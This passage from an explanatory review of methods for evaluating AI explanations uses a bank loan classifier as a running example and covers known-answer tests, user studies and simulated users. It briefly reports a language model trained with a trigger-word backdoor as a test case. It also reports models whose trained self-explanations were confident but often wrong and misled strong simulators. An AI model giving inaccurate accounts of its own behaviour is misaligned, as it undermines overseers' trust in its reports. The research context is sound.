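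Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, describe four possible readings of any heatmap, because the model and the explanation method can each be sound or flawed. In a known-answer test, the developers have already established how the model behaves, so a wrong explanation must come from a flaw in the method. Officers' intuitions are still useful outside the test, where a list that looks odd to them may be the first sign of a bad rule that nobody planted.

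### Synthetic data with known important features

The oldest way to know the right explanation in advance is to generate the data. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) provided datasets with known statistical distributions, from which researchers could calculate the right importance scores exactly. The paper recommends developing methods on such data and then running trials with people on real data.

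In some datasets, the right explanation differs from case to case. *Hide&Seek* (2026) tests a new explanation method on six datasets used in earlier research. In three of them, one input determines which of the others matter. The new method was the best at identifying the important inputs in each case. The researchers had set the rival methods to look for the correct number of important inputs, which a bank wouldn't know for its real classifier.

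Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish between defining the right explanation by how researchers generated the data and defining it by what the trained model does, and they use the second definition. Their images show birds made of six parts, such as a beak and wings, and they measure a part's importance by how far the model's output falls when they remove it. The training data included birds with missing parts, so these images resembled ones the model was trained on.

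They tested nine methods on silhouettes of the birds, on time series made from the birds' outlines, and on tables with three inputs. The table below shows how similar five of the methods' explanations were to the answer key, where 1 is a perfect match. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP, and RISE hides random parts of the input. Gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input, and Integrated Gradients adds up this sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one.

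| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | Not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | Not tested | 0.64 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | Not tested | 0.98 |

No method did well throughout. Gradient was almost certain to score well on tables, where it got 0.98, because the researchers defined an input's importance as the fall in output when they lowered that input by one step out of 100, which is almost what Gradient measures. Integrated Gradients compared each input with zero, so its answer could differ from the researchers' and still be right.

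### Unit tests for explanation methods

In software engineering, a unit test checks one small piece of a program by itself. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to methods that give each input an importance score. They built small neural networks and set the weights by hand instead of training them, so they know exactly what each network does. One computes a weighted sum. In another, some inputs cancel others, much as a normal temperature is less reassuring when a patient has taken a fever-reducing drug.

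All the methods were nearly perfect on the weighted sum, with average squared errors of 0.005 or less. With cancelling inputs, the errors ranged from 0.055 for Shapley value sampling, which tries many combinations of inputs, to 0.470 for KernelSHAP, which fits a simple linear model.

One unit test revealed a discrepancy in Captum, a popular software library. Captum's version of the DeepLIFT method had an average error of 62.9 on a network with irrelevant inputs, where the error should have been close to zero. The library applied a normalisation step at a different point from the one DeepLIFT's designers had recommended. Moving the step to the recommended point reduced the error to zero.

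Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. A good method should assign most of the importance to that word. For the version that responded more reliably, removing each piece of the prompt in turn assigned 100% of the importance to the trigger, while LIME assigned 37% and Integrated Gradients 4%. For the other version, no method assigned the trigger more than 8%, but that version followed the planted rule less reliably, so the methods may not be the only cause of the low scores.

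*Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that a unit test of any part of an explanation method must be a user study, because explanations are meant to give users accurate beliefs about the system. I agree about the purpose, but requiring a user study for every test is too strict. Users' ratings would probably never have revealed the problem in Captum, and the bank would want to fix a fault like that before taking up its officers' time.

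### False cues shown to people

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a false cue by putting every bird in their training images against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier gave the matching label for 97% of backgrounds with no animal, which confirmed that it had learned the cue.

The researchers compared heatmaps from 15 methods with two answer keys. The first key marked the background as important, and most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 for similarity. With the second key, all the scores were between 0.78 and 0.98. But the researchers had weighted this key by each method's own heatmap of the background, so they were partly comparing each method with itself. One method scored 0.98 on the second key and 0.075 on the first.

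In the user study, 54 people played quality testers for a company selling a classifier of dog breeds. They saw its predictions with heatmaps and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend selling it. With three kinds of heatmap, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the second model's heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong.

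Those participants could see what the cue was if they looked. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters that people know what to look for in a second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in images, including X-rays of hands and knees. To confirm that a model used a cue, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes and measured the share that moved to the cue's class. They required a share above 85%, which the bank's planted classifier would pass with 94%. Models with a share below 10% for every cue served as controls.

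The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but often also when the model didn't. With dog breeds, simple gradient heatmaps matched the planted answer slightly better for the control model (0.76) than for the model that used the tag (0.71). The methods had trouble with the blur in every test.

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model, and warned roughly half of them about possible false cues. The table gives median ratings from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

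| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | False cue, no warning | False cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of chosen concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and were shown how important each concept was to the model leaned towards rejecting the model with the false cue. Showing the importance of concepts can test only concepts somebody has thought of. The explanations had some use for people without a warning, whose median rating fell from 4 to 3, but a 3 is neutral and would not have stopped the model's release. When the explanations were training examples, the sound model also got a 3.

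Later work has made heatmaps look less reliable for this purpose. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers on three versions of a set of cat and dog photos. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The first classifier clearly used the watermark, since its performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) when the watermark was no longer more common on dogs.

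All five explanation methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance for every classifier. When the researchers compared the first two classifiers, whether the watermark had been informative in training accounted for only 2–3% of the variation in its importance. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the classifier, produced similar heatmaps. Someone who saw only the first classifier's heatmaps would have concluded that the methods had found the false cue.

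Some of the watermark's importance in the other classifiers may be legitimate, because a watermark can hide part of a dog and a classifier may have to process it in order to ignore it. But a developer wants to know whether the watermark is a false cue, and these heatmaps barely differed between the two cases. For some methods, the watermark even lost importance when Clark and colleagues reversed the number code for light and dark, though the pictures stayed the same. The bank could run a similar check by changing the number that stands for Area 9.

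### Correct explanations that people don't understand

Users may still learn little from an explanation method that passes all these tests. In their study of highlighted line charts, mentioned earlier, Baer and colleagues mainly wanted to know how correct an explanation has to be before people can use it. They generated wiggly lines and added a peak to each line in Class A and a valley to each line in Class B, in both cases at a random place. The lines had other peaks and valleys about as large, so people needed the highlighting to know where to look, but it didn't show them whether they would find a peak or a valley there.

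The participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, predicted the class of 20 lines and saw the right answer after each. They then predicted 20 more without feedback and described the pattern they thought the AI used. The researchers had registered their main analysis in advance.

| Share of the highlighting in the right place | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
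| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. The falls from 100% to 70% and from 85% to 70% were statistically significant. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and could be anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of two.

The average of 69% combines two very different groups. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, which a guesser has only a 0.6% chance of doing. Many of the others did about as well as guessers. Only 12 of those 23 could name the right pattern, though some of the other 11 may have been unable to put such shapes into words.

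The task was artificial, and even a perfect user might have got some lines wrong because the random wiggles could mask the peak or valley. Still, the study is good evidence that a correct explanation isn't enough, because people also had to work out how to use it. Across the four groups, 23 participants described only the highlighting, not the line underneath.

Everyone in the study got some kind of highlighting, so it can't show whether poor explanations are worse than none. Other studies suggest they can be. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, found that people reviewing videos with an AI system did worse with inaccurate explanations than with accurate ones or none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting an image classifier's outputs.

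### When the answer key is wrong or incomplete

A model may solve the task in a way the designer didn't plan. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that a known link between an input and the label doesn't guarantee that a network will use that input. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example in which the importance scores from the data generator disagree with how the trained network divides the cases.

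Suppose the bank had used applicants' real postcodes, and most people in Area 9 had low incomes. The classifier might have learned to decline applicants with low incomes instead of applicants from Area 9. A feature list with income at the top would be right, but the developers would mark it wrong. High accuracy wouldn't rule this out, because both rules give the same output for most applicants. Assigning postcodes at random prevents the problem, and changing only an applicant's postcode would detect it.

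There may also be more than one right explanation. A planted rule might decline anyone with three missed payments or more than $20,000 of debt. For an applicant with both, either is reason enough. If the developers measure importance by removing one fact at a time, neither seems to matter, because the other still leads to "decline". They should accept either answer or leave such applicants out of the test. Strongly correlated facts cause a similar problem, since a classifier can use one in place of another.

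Results from toy cases may not carry over to real systems. When Lee and colleagues repeated their tests on trained networks, the ranking of methods changed. On their hand-built network with cancelling inputs, Shapley value sampling had a much smaller error than Integrated Gradients (0.055 against 0.175). On trained networks, Integrated Gradients was slightly ahead (0.060 against 0.068). The trained networks had learned the rule only approximately, so the right explanation was also less certain.

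Planted cues also tend to be simpler than real ones. A rule that lets the postcode override everything else is about the easiest for an explanation method to find. The developers could make the test more realistic by planting weaker rules, such as one that declines Area 9 applicants only if they ask for more than $10,000, and reporting a hit rate for each.

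## Replacing participants with simulated users

A comparative test can need hundreds of officers per group, which may be more than the bank employs. Some evaluators therefore replace participants with a simulated user, a program or language model that takes the same test. It receives what a participant would see, usually an explanation and a test input, and predicts the system's output. The evaluator treats its accuracy as an estimate of how much the explanation would help a person.

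A simulated user can take a test thousands of times in a day, so a developer can compare dozens of explanation methods, or the same method with different settings. The comparison is useful only if the methods that help simulated users also help people.

### Training a program to take the test

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed SimEvals, an early general method for simulating users. For each explanation method, they train a separate machine learning model, the agent, on examples of what a participant would see, paired with the right answers. They then test each agent on new cases. If the agent for one method does much better than the agent for another, the first method's explanations contain more information useful for the task.

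The researchers tried this on three tasks. For predicting a classifier's output, they compared the agents with the people in Hase and Bansal's study of income data. The other two tasks were to judge whether a model's output would rise if a certain input rose, and to detect a fault in the training data, where someone had filled in missing ages with the average age. For each of these two tasks, they recruited 80 people, 20 per setting. Each person answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions. GAM in the table stands for generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input and so provides its own explanation.

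| Task | Information shown | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| Predict the output | Anchor | 94% | 76% |
| Predict the output | No explanation | 89% | 71% |
| Judge the direction of change | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| Judge the direction of change | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| Judge the direction of change | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| Judge the direction of change | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
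| Detect the data fault | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| Detect the data fault | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| Detect the data fault | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| Detect the data fault | Model's outputs only | 67% | 41% |

The agents and the people did best with the same methods, and the best method depended on the task. LIME was the only method that helped with the direction of change, but it was much worse than SHAP and GAM for detecting the data fault. But an agent's score is a poor guide to how well people will do. Agents were nearly perfect with the best methods on the last two tasks, while people got about two thirds of the answers right.

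People who saw SHAP explanations judged the direction of change correctly only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They may have assumed that a positive SHAP score means a higher input would raise the output, which doesn't follow. An agent trained on the right answers learns not to rely on a misleading cue like this, but people may keep relying on it.

The researchers also used the agents to help design the study. With SHAP explanations of a single case, an agent detected the data fault 63% of the time, compared with 84% for ten cases and 100% for 1,000. The researchers therefore showed people 1,000 cases at once in scatter plots.

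### Forming hypotheses in simulation

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to generate hypotheses and then tested them on people. It compared properties of explanations instead of named methods. An explanation could be as faithful as possible, sparse (using few features), robust (changing little between similar inputs), or both sparse and robust.

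Their simulated user was a small decision tree that learned from ten examples and rounded numbers to one significant figure. A second version, representing people with limited attention, added up only the two largest feature weights when predicting an output. The researchers simulated 18 combinations of task, system and user, and chose four to test on people. For these four, the simulations predicted 17 differences between kinds of explanation.

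The researchers recruited 287 people online to make decisions about the health of imaginary aliens, and analysed the 156 who passed comprehension checks. Seven of the 17 predicted differences were statistically significant, and none were significant in the opposite direction. With only about ten people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or more, so some of the other ten predicted differences may also be real.

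Among the better-scoring half of each group, 13 of the 17 differences were significant. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because choosing people by test score makes each group look more uniform than it is. Results were least encouraging under time pressure, where the simulation with limited attention predicted five differences and none were significant among all participants.

People outperformed the simulated user on one task, judging whether a decision had relied on a forbidden feature. Many people worked out that any nonzero weight meant it had. The decision tree had learned a higher cut-off from its ten examples, so it missed the small weights.

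### ConSim and its replication

Language models can read explanations without special training, so they are much easier to use as simulated users. Hase, Zhang and colleagues had already used one to measure leakage. A newer test, ConSim (2025), evaluates concept-based explanations. Concepts are themes that a method finds in a classifier's internal activity and presents as lists of words. If a classifier guesses people's jobs from their biographies, the concept for "dentist" might include "dentistry" and "teeth".

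In ConSim, a language model reads a description of the task, 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, and explanations. It then predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts without explanations. Other versions of the test leave out the explanations, or both the explanations and the example texts. The classifier is wrong on half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. The original study found that three ways of extracting concepts helped the simulator, while two were worse than no explanation.

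Poché, Jourdan and colleagues repeated the test in September 2026 in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, with six datasets and ten times as many random selections of texts. They used different classifiers and a different main simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, but got broadly the same ranking of methods. They also tested word highlights and written rationales, and repeated the main comparison with three other simulators.

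The simulator often did well without any explanation, scoring above 0.7 on several datasets when it saw only the task description and the class names. To score 0.7, it had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4). Presumably some texts mislead almost any reader, such as a surgeon's biography that mostly describes general medical work.

Explanations raised the scores of three of the four simulators, but the gains were small compared with the variation between settings. Scores for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, tended to fall. The content of the explanations sometimes made no difference. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist concept with words about dentistry. Another used words such as "professor" and "faculty", and marked them as counting against "dentist". The simulator's average score was 0.712 with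 both.

Poché and colleagues suggest that simulators mostly take a shortcut by solving the classification task themselves, as people sometimes do. Explanations helped most on a dataset with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator couldn't easily work out the label. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier even when the two disagreed generally lowered the scores. The researchers claim only that explanations change few of the simulators' predictions, not that simulators ignore them.

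### What happens when the labels are hidden

To prevent this shortcut, ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as "Class 1". The simulator then has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. But an explanation can directly reveal a label's meaning. To test for this, Poché and colleagues added a baseline in which each "concept" was a class name, so the explanation for Class 0 might be just "surgeon". This baseline scored higher than every real concept method whenever the class names were hidden, though it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

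In this invented example, the bank asks a language model to predict its classifier's outputs for 100 applications, half of which the classifier got wrong.

| Labels | Explanation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| "Approve" and "decline" | None | 70% |
| "Approve" and "decline" | Missed payments count most, then debt | 72% |
| "Class 1" and "Class 2" | None | 50% |
| "Class 1" and "Class 2" | Class 1 goes with missed payments and debt | 66% |
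| "Class 1" and "Class 2" | Class 1 means "decline" | 70% |

With the real labels, the language model predicts the classifier's outputs using common sense about who should get a loan. It matches all 50 of the right outputs and 20 of the 50 wrong ones, and the explanation adds only two points. With hidden labels, the same explanation seems to add 16 points, but much of this gain may come from the language model inferring that Class 1 means "decline", since telling it that alone adds 20 points. An explanation that conveyed something about this particular classifier should raise the language model's accuracy above 70%.

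Poché and colleagues recommend adding a baseline that names the classes to any test with hidden labels, and including many of the classifier's mistakes. They also recommend using several simulators, reporting their results separately and giving more weight to the better ones. Evaluators should repeat the test enough times to get stable scores, and report the size of each gain as well as its statistical significance. The task should be unfamiliar or difficult enough that the simulator can't solve it from what it already knows. The bank's planted postcode rule would work well, because common sense gives no reason to decline applicants from Area 9.

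The simulators in this study were fairly small and did not reason before answering. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task without them.

### Highlighted evidence and written reasoning

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared two kinds of explanation for language models that answer questions about a passage. Verbalised feature attributions state in words which parts of the input influenced the answer most. Rationales are written by the models themselves, either as step-by-step reasoning before the answer or as a justification afterwards. The simulated user, GPT-5-mini, predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without the explanation of the model's first answer. There were 1,204 pairs of questions.

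The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words within it | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten fluently by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
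| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A plain template that quoted the most influential sentence was far more useful to the simulator than a fluent rewritten version. Step-by-step reasoning remained the most useful kind of explanation when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini in a check on Llama 3.

Most of the gain from step-by-step reasoning probably came from information about the passage. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, almost as much as those models' own reasoning did (20.3). In one of the paper's examples, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning included the observation that the passage didn't mention such an office, which made it easy to predict that the model would decline to answer.

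Hong and Roth don't establish how closely these results match what people would do. In their earlier study, explanations improved people's predictions of GPT-4's answers by only two points. That study used different questions and models, so the results aren't directly comparable, but it is a reason not to expect people to gain 20 points.

### Explanations that help weak simulators and mislead strong ones

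The choice of simulator can determine whether an explanation seems to help or harm. In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* reported experiments on unexpected behaviour by language models, mostly in response to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when asked to explain some code. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30.

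The researchers trained two models on tens of thousands of explanations based on experiments like this, and asked them to explain their own behaviour in new cases. Five simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour, once from the conversation alone and once with the model's explanation as well.

Before the training, the models' explanations didn't help any of the simulators. After it, they helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate than they would have been with no explanations. The trained models wrote confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. A developer who used only a weak simulator would have concluded that the training had worked.

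The researchers point out that this kind of test may also understate what the models learned. A weak simulator may be unable to apply a largely correct explanation, while a strong one already predicts well from the conversation alone, so the explanation can't improve its predictions much. It isn't obvious which simulator is more like a person. For example, a strong simulator may have more information about language models than a loan officer does, but less about loans.

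These results differ from those in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne and colleagues, where models' explanations did help with prediction. The August researchers suggest the tasks may account for the difference. Mayne and colleagues used classification decisions based on tables of facts, whereas the August experiments involved odd behaviour in response to long, open-ended prompts. An explanation that names one fact in a table is probably easier to apply to a new case. If the bank used a language model to assess loan applications, its task would be closer to those Mayne and colleagues used.

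### Language models that fill in questionnaires

Language models can also rate explanations in place of people. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated a study of causal and counterfactual explanations with seven models as participants. The models rated their agreement with the statement "This explanation was helpful", predicted a system's outputs and rated their confidence. The task had two versions, one about legal alcohol limits for driving and one about the safety of unfamiliar chemicals.

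The original study had nine main statistical results, and the two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, reproduced six. Agreement was best for predictions and worst for confidence. This is weak evidence that simulated users can replace participants, because if each result had an even chance of matching, a model would reproduce at least six about a quarter of the time, and these were the best two of seven models.

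*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 newer models on adaptations of five human studies. Two of these studies used ratings from 1 to 7. In one, the models read a film recommendation with one of five kinds of explanation, or with none, and rated how likely they were to see the film. The rank correlation between a model's average ratings and people's ranged from 0.41 to 0.90 and averaged 0.76.

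The 14 models also rated how willing they would be to follow advice on getting a rejected loan approved. All were less willing when the advice required bigger changes, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.76. The researchers counted a higher correlation as better agreement with people, but people's willingness had been only moderately related to the size of the changes. A model with a correlation of 0.76 might therefore be less like people than one with 0.5.

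The other three studies measured performance and compared only three conditions each, so a random ranking would correlate positively with the right one half the time. The models' rankings did so in 39 of 42 cases, but models trained on similar data may share the same errors, so the cases can't be treated as independent. One of the three studies also included a text task, which the researchers left out of the main analysis because the models did so well without help that explanations could make little difference.

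Kenny and colleagues argue that the models' ratings don't have to be accurate to rank explanations correctly. A language model may rate everything too high and still put the methods in the right order. The order is sure to survive if

|error for A − error for B| < |people's rating of A − people's rating of B|

where each error is the language model's average rating minus people's. Suppose officers give Method A an average of 4.2 and Method B 3.6. If a language model overrates A by 0.3 and B by 0.7, its averages are 4.5 and 4.3, and A still comes first. If it overrates B by 1.0, perhaps because it likes complete sentences, B comes first with 4.6. The smaller the real difference between two methods, the less a developer can trust the simulated ranking.

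Asking the same language model more times doesn't solve this problem. Kenny and colleagues found that about 100 responses were usually enough to get a stable ranking, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. Repeated answers from one model also don't reproduce the differences between people, so a developer shouldn't count each answer as a separate participant.

### What to screen and what to test on people

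Simulated users are most useful for ruling out explanations that lack the necessary information. In the SimEvals comparisons, the explanations that helped the agent only a little did not detectably help people. An agent trained from scratch is better suited to this than a language model that already knows the task, because it has to get its information from the input and the explanation. But an agent can fail where people would succeed, as the decision tree did with the forbidden feature, so it's worth trying more than one kind of agent before rejecting a method.

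A pass is much harder to interpret than a failure. The agent's success shows that the explanation contains the information, but officers may miss it, misread it, or be too busy to use it. Simulated users have also been least reliable at reproducing people's confidence and their behavior under time pressure, both of which matter to a bank. Developers still need to test with people to choose between methods with similar scores, and to find out whether users like an explanation enough to keep reading it.

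The bank could start by testing a dozen versions of its feature lists and counterfactuals on simulated users, alongside a control with no explanation and a baseline that names the output. It could drop the versions that fail with every simulated user and test the best two or three on officers. If it has already tested some explanations on officers, it should first check whether simulated users rank them in the same order as the officers' results.

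## Combining the strategies and reading disagreement

One study can combine the strategies. When the bank compares feature lists with counterfactuals, for example, it can also collect ratings, score restatements, test predictions and count good decisions.

In *Alterfactual Explanations*, Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022) used three measures in one comparison. An alterfactual changes irrelevant facts as much as possible to show that the output stays the same. Participants learned about an imaginary AI that classed a historical document as forged if it had 50 words or fewer, or if it had 51 to 150 words and was on light or medium parchment. The year of creation never mattered. The 113 participants saw alterfactuals, counterfactuals, both or neither. They predicted the AI's output for eight documents, rated how relevant each fact was to its decisions, and then completed the Explanation Satisfaction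 Scale. Because the researchers had written the AI's rules, they knew that the explanations were true.

The alterfactual group best understood which facts mattered, but the groups did not differ significantly in their predictions or satisfaction. This makes sense, since an alterfactual can show that parchment colour is irrelevant for a 40-word document without showing where the word limits lie.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers moved people who never opened an explanation into the group without explanations, and their statistics imply that only 45 people remained in the other three groups. Those 45 were partly self-selected, so random assignment no longer prevents selection bias in the comparison. The result for predictions is also inconsistent, because an F statistic of 2.63 would give a p-value of about 0.05, not the reported 0.217.

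### Choosing measures that fit the use

What the bank should measure depends on what the explanations are for. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 people with investments to rate, from 1 to 5, how important 12 criteria were for different uses. The table gives the three highest average ratings for four of the uses. The last column adds measures that would suit each use.

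| Use of the explanation | Criteria rated most important | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a model | Faithfulness (4.66), openness about the explanation's limits (4.36), completeness (4.28) | Known-answer tests on many kinds of case |
| Judging what a system can do | Ease of understanding, communicating uncertainty, openness about limits (4.24 each) | Restatement; predicting where the system will fail |
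| Deciding on a case | Communicating uncertainty (4.31), openness about limits (4.24), faithfulness (4.22) | Good decisions, counted separately for right and wrong outputs |
| Learning about a subject | Stability across similar cases (4.27), faithfulness (4.24), ease of understanding (4.19) | Restatement; predictions on new cases |

Liao and colleagues distinguish these criteria from outcomes, such as better decisions or faults found in a model. They also point out that a prediction test doesn't show whether people know when the system's output is uncertain, which their participants considered most important for decisions. They suggest testing this directly. The bank could show officers 20 outputs with explanations, ask which ones were uncertain, and compare the answers with the classifier's estimated probabilities.

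The ratings are opinions that a fairly small sample of people gave about imagined tasks, and Liao and colleagues warn that they may not reflect how people behave. They are reasonably useful for choosing which measures to consider, but unreliable for deciding how much weight to give each one.

### An order that saves officers' time

The known-answer test should come first, because it takes none of the officers' time and can rule out a method before anyone reads its explanations. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, also recommend saving users' time. Their procedure has five steps: choose the relevant qualities, look for existing measures, set aside those that don't need users' opinions, rank the rest by importance, and check that the final selection fits the study's aims. They note that a survey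 with 20 questions is too long if users have only five minutes.

Next, in a small pilot, 10 to 12 officers use the explanations and then describe how the classifier works. The developers look for shared misconceptions, such as a belief that the classifier uses age, and for prediction items that are too easy or too hard. They can then reword the explanations. If they also change how the method calculates the explanations, they should repeat the known-answer test.

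The controlled comparison comes last, with officers who were not in the pilot. It needs a group for each of the two methods, a group with no explanation and a group with an empty one. Prediction can be the main measure, with ratings as a secondary one. If officers will use the explanations to decide on loans, the bank should also test decisions on past loans, since Buçinca and colleagues found that the method that works better on a prediction task may not work better for decisions.

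A bank with only 20 officers can't run the last step properly. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues argue that with only a few users, a thorough qualitative study is more informative than a quantitative one.

### How one measure changes the next

Officers who restate how the classifier works before a prediction test will probably predict better, because explaining something to oneself improves understanding. But restating might also entrench a mistake. Mueller and colleagues describe research on "knowledge shields", arguments learners use to protect an oversimplified view from correction. An officer who has just written that age matters may explain away the cases that suggest otherwise.

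Giving both groups the same tasks in the same order doesn't fully solve this, because restating may help one method more than the other. In this invented example, officers predict 16 outputs:

| Group | Method A, average right | Method B, average right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction test only | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Restatement, then prediction test | 12.5 | 11.8 |

Method A's list gives users more to rehearse, so they gain more from restating it. Without the restatement, Method B's users do better. Officers won't write essays about the classifier in their ordinary work, so the first row is the better guide to which method will help them there.

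Tests also change ratings, especially if people see their results, as in the study by Chromik and colleagues.

Explanations can change what people mean by a rating. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants reported the same level of understanding before and after seeing explanations of an AI system, yet described in words how their understanding had improved. They had also discovered how much more there was to know, so they were judging themselves by a higher standard. The paper suggests also asking people how much information they feel they have, from "very little" to "very much".

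For the bank's main comparison, a sensible session would start with the prediction test, followed by ratings, an open restatement and then cued questions. Officers would see their results only at the end. Every group should get the same test items, because the difficulty of the test can affect the ratings.

### What studies combine in practice

The review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues covers 82 user studies of explanations in healthcare. Of these, 41 used only quantitative methods (such as rating scales), 10 used only qualitative methods (such as interviews), and 31 used both. The mixed studies looked at almost seven qualities of an explanation on average, compared with about four in the studies that used only quantitative methods.

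Studies that mixed methods usually added interviews to ratings. Interviews can reveal why people gave a rating but can't establish whether they were right. Of the 33 studies that assessed understanding, 17 relied on self-reports alone, and only two used questionnaires to assess users' mental models. Only four of the 82 studies compared explanation methods. About half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer participants.

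The review also warns that users can understand an explanation without understanding the model. In one study, most of the medical experts found the charts easy to interpret and could pick out the influential facts, but did not understand how the model worked.

Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, combined more kinds of measure than most studies, but with very few participants. Their October 2026 study compared a chatbot with a dashboard. Both offered the same explanations of a decision tree that predicts heart disease, including feature lists, counterfactuals and a tool for changing a patient's details. Each participant used both interfaces in counterbalanced order, answering six questions with each and then rating it from 1 to 5. Three participants also gave interviews.

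| Measure | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the model's output for a patient | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Found the effect of changing one fact | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Named the fact that mattered most for that patient | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Described the model (chatbot) or the dataset (dashboard) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ease of use, clarity and felt understanding | 2 points higher (median difference) | |
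| Trust and likely future use | No median difference | No median difference |

With the dashboard, all five participants named the fact that mattered most to the model overall rather than the one that mattered most for the patient. Two noted that the question was ambiguous. The dashboard showed both kinds of information side by side, while the chatbot answered about the specific patient. The combined measures suggest a specific fault to fix, which ratings alone could not have done.

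The chatbot caused a different mistake. One participant described the heart disease model as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the conversation. Someone who believes this can't judge the predictions properly, even if they find the chatbot clear.

Four people answered the question about the most important fact better with the chatbot, and none did worse. If the interfaces were equally good, all four differences would favor the same one one time in eight, so even this contrast could be chance. Each set of questions was also tied to one interface, so the dashboard's patient may have been harder. Barbu and colleagues recruited ten people but excluded half, whose answers suggested they had used AI or were taking part only for the money. They treat the results as a guide to design, not as proof that either interface is better. All three interviewees wanted a tool that combined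 the chatbot and the dashboard.

The six questions mostly tested whether people could find information while using the interface, and none tested whether they could predict the model's outputs afterwards. The researchers chose a small decision tree partly because its reasoning is easy to inspect, but they don't report formally checking the explanations against it.

### When the results point in different directions

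Different measures often disagree. Baer and colleagues describe a study by Kares and colleagues that compared three heatmap methods on people's ratings, their test performance and computed scores for the explanations. The best method varied with the kind of measure.

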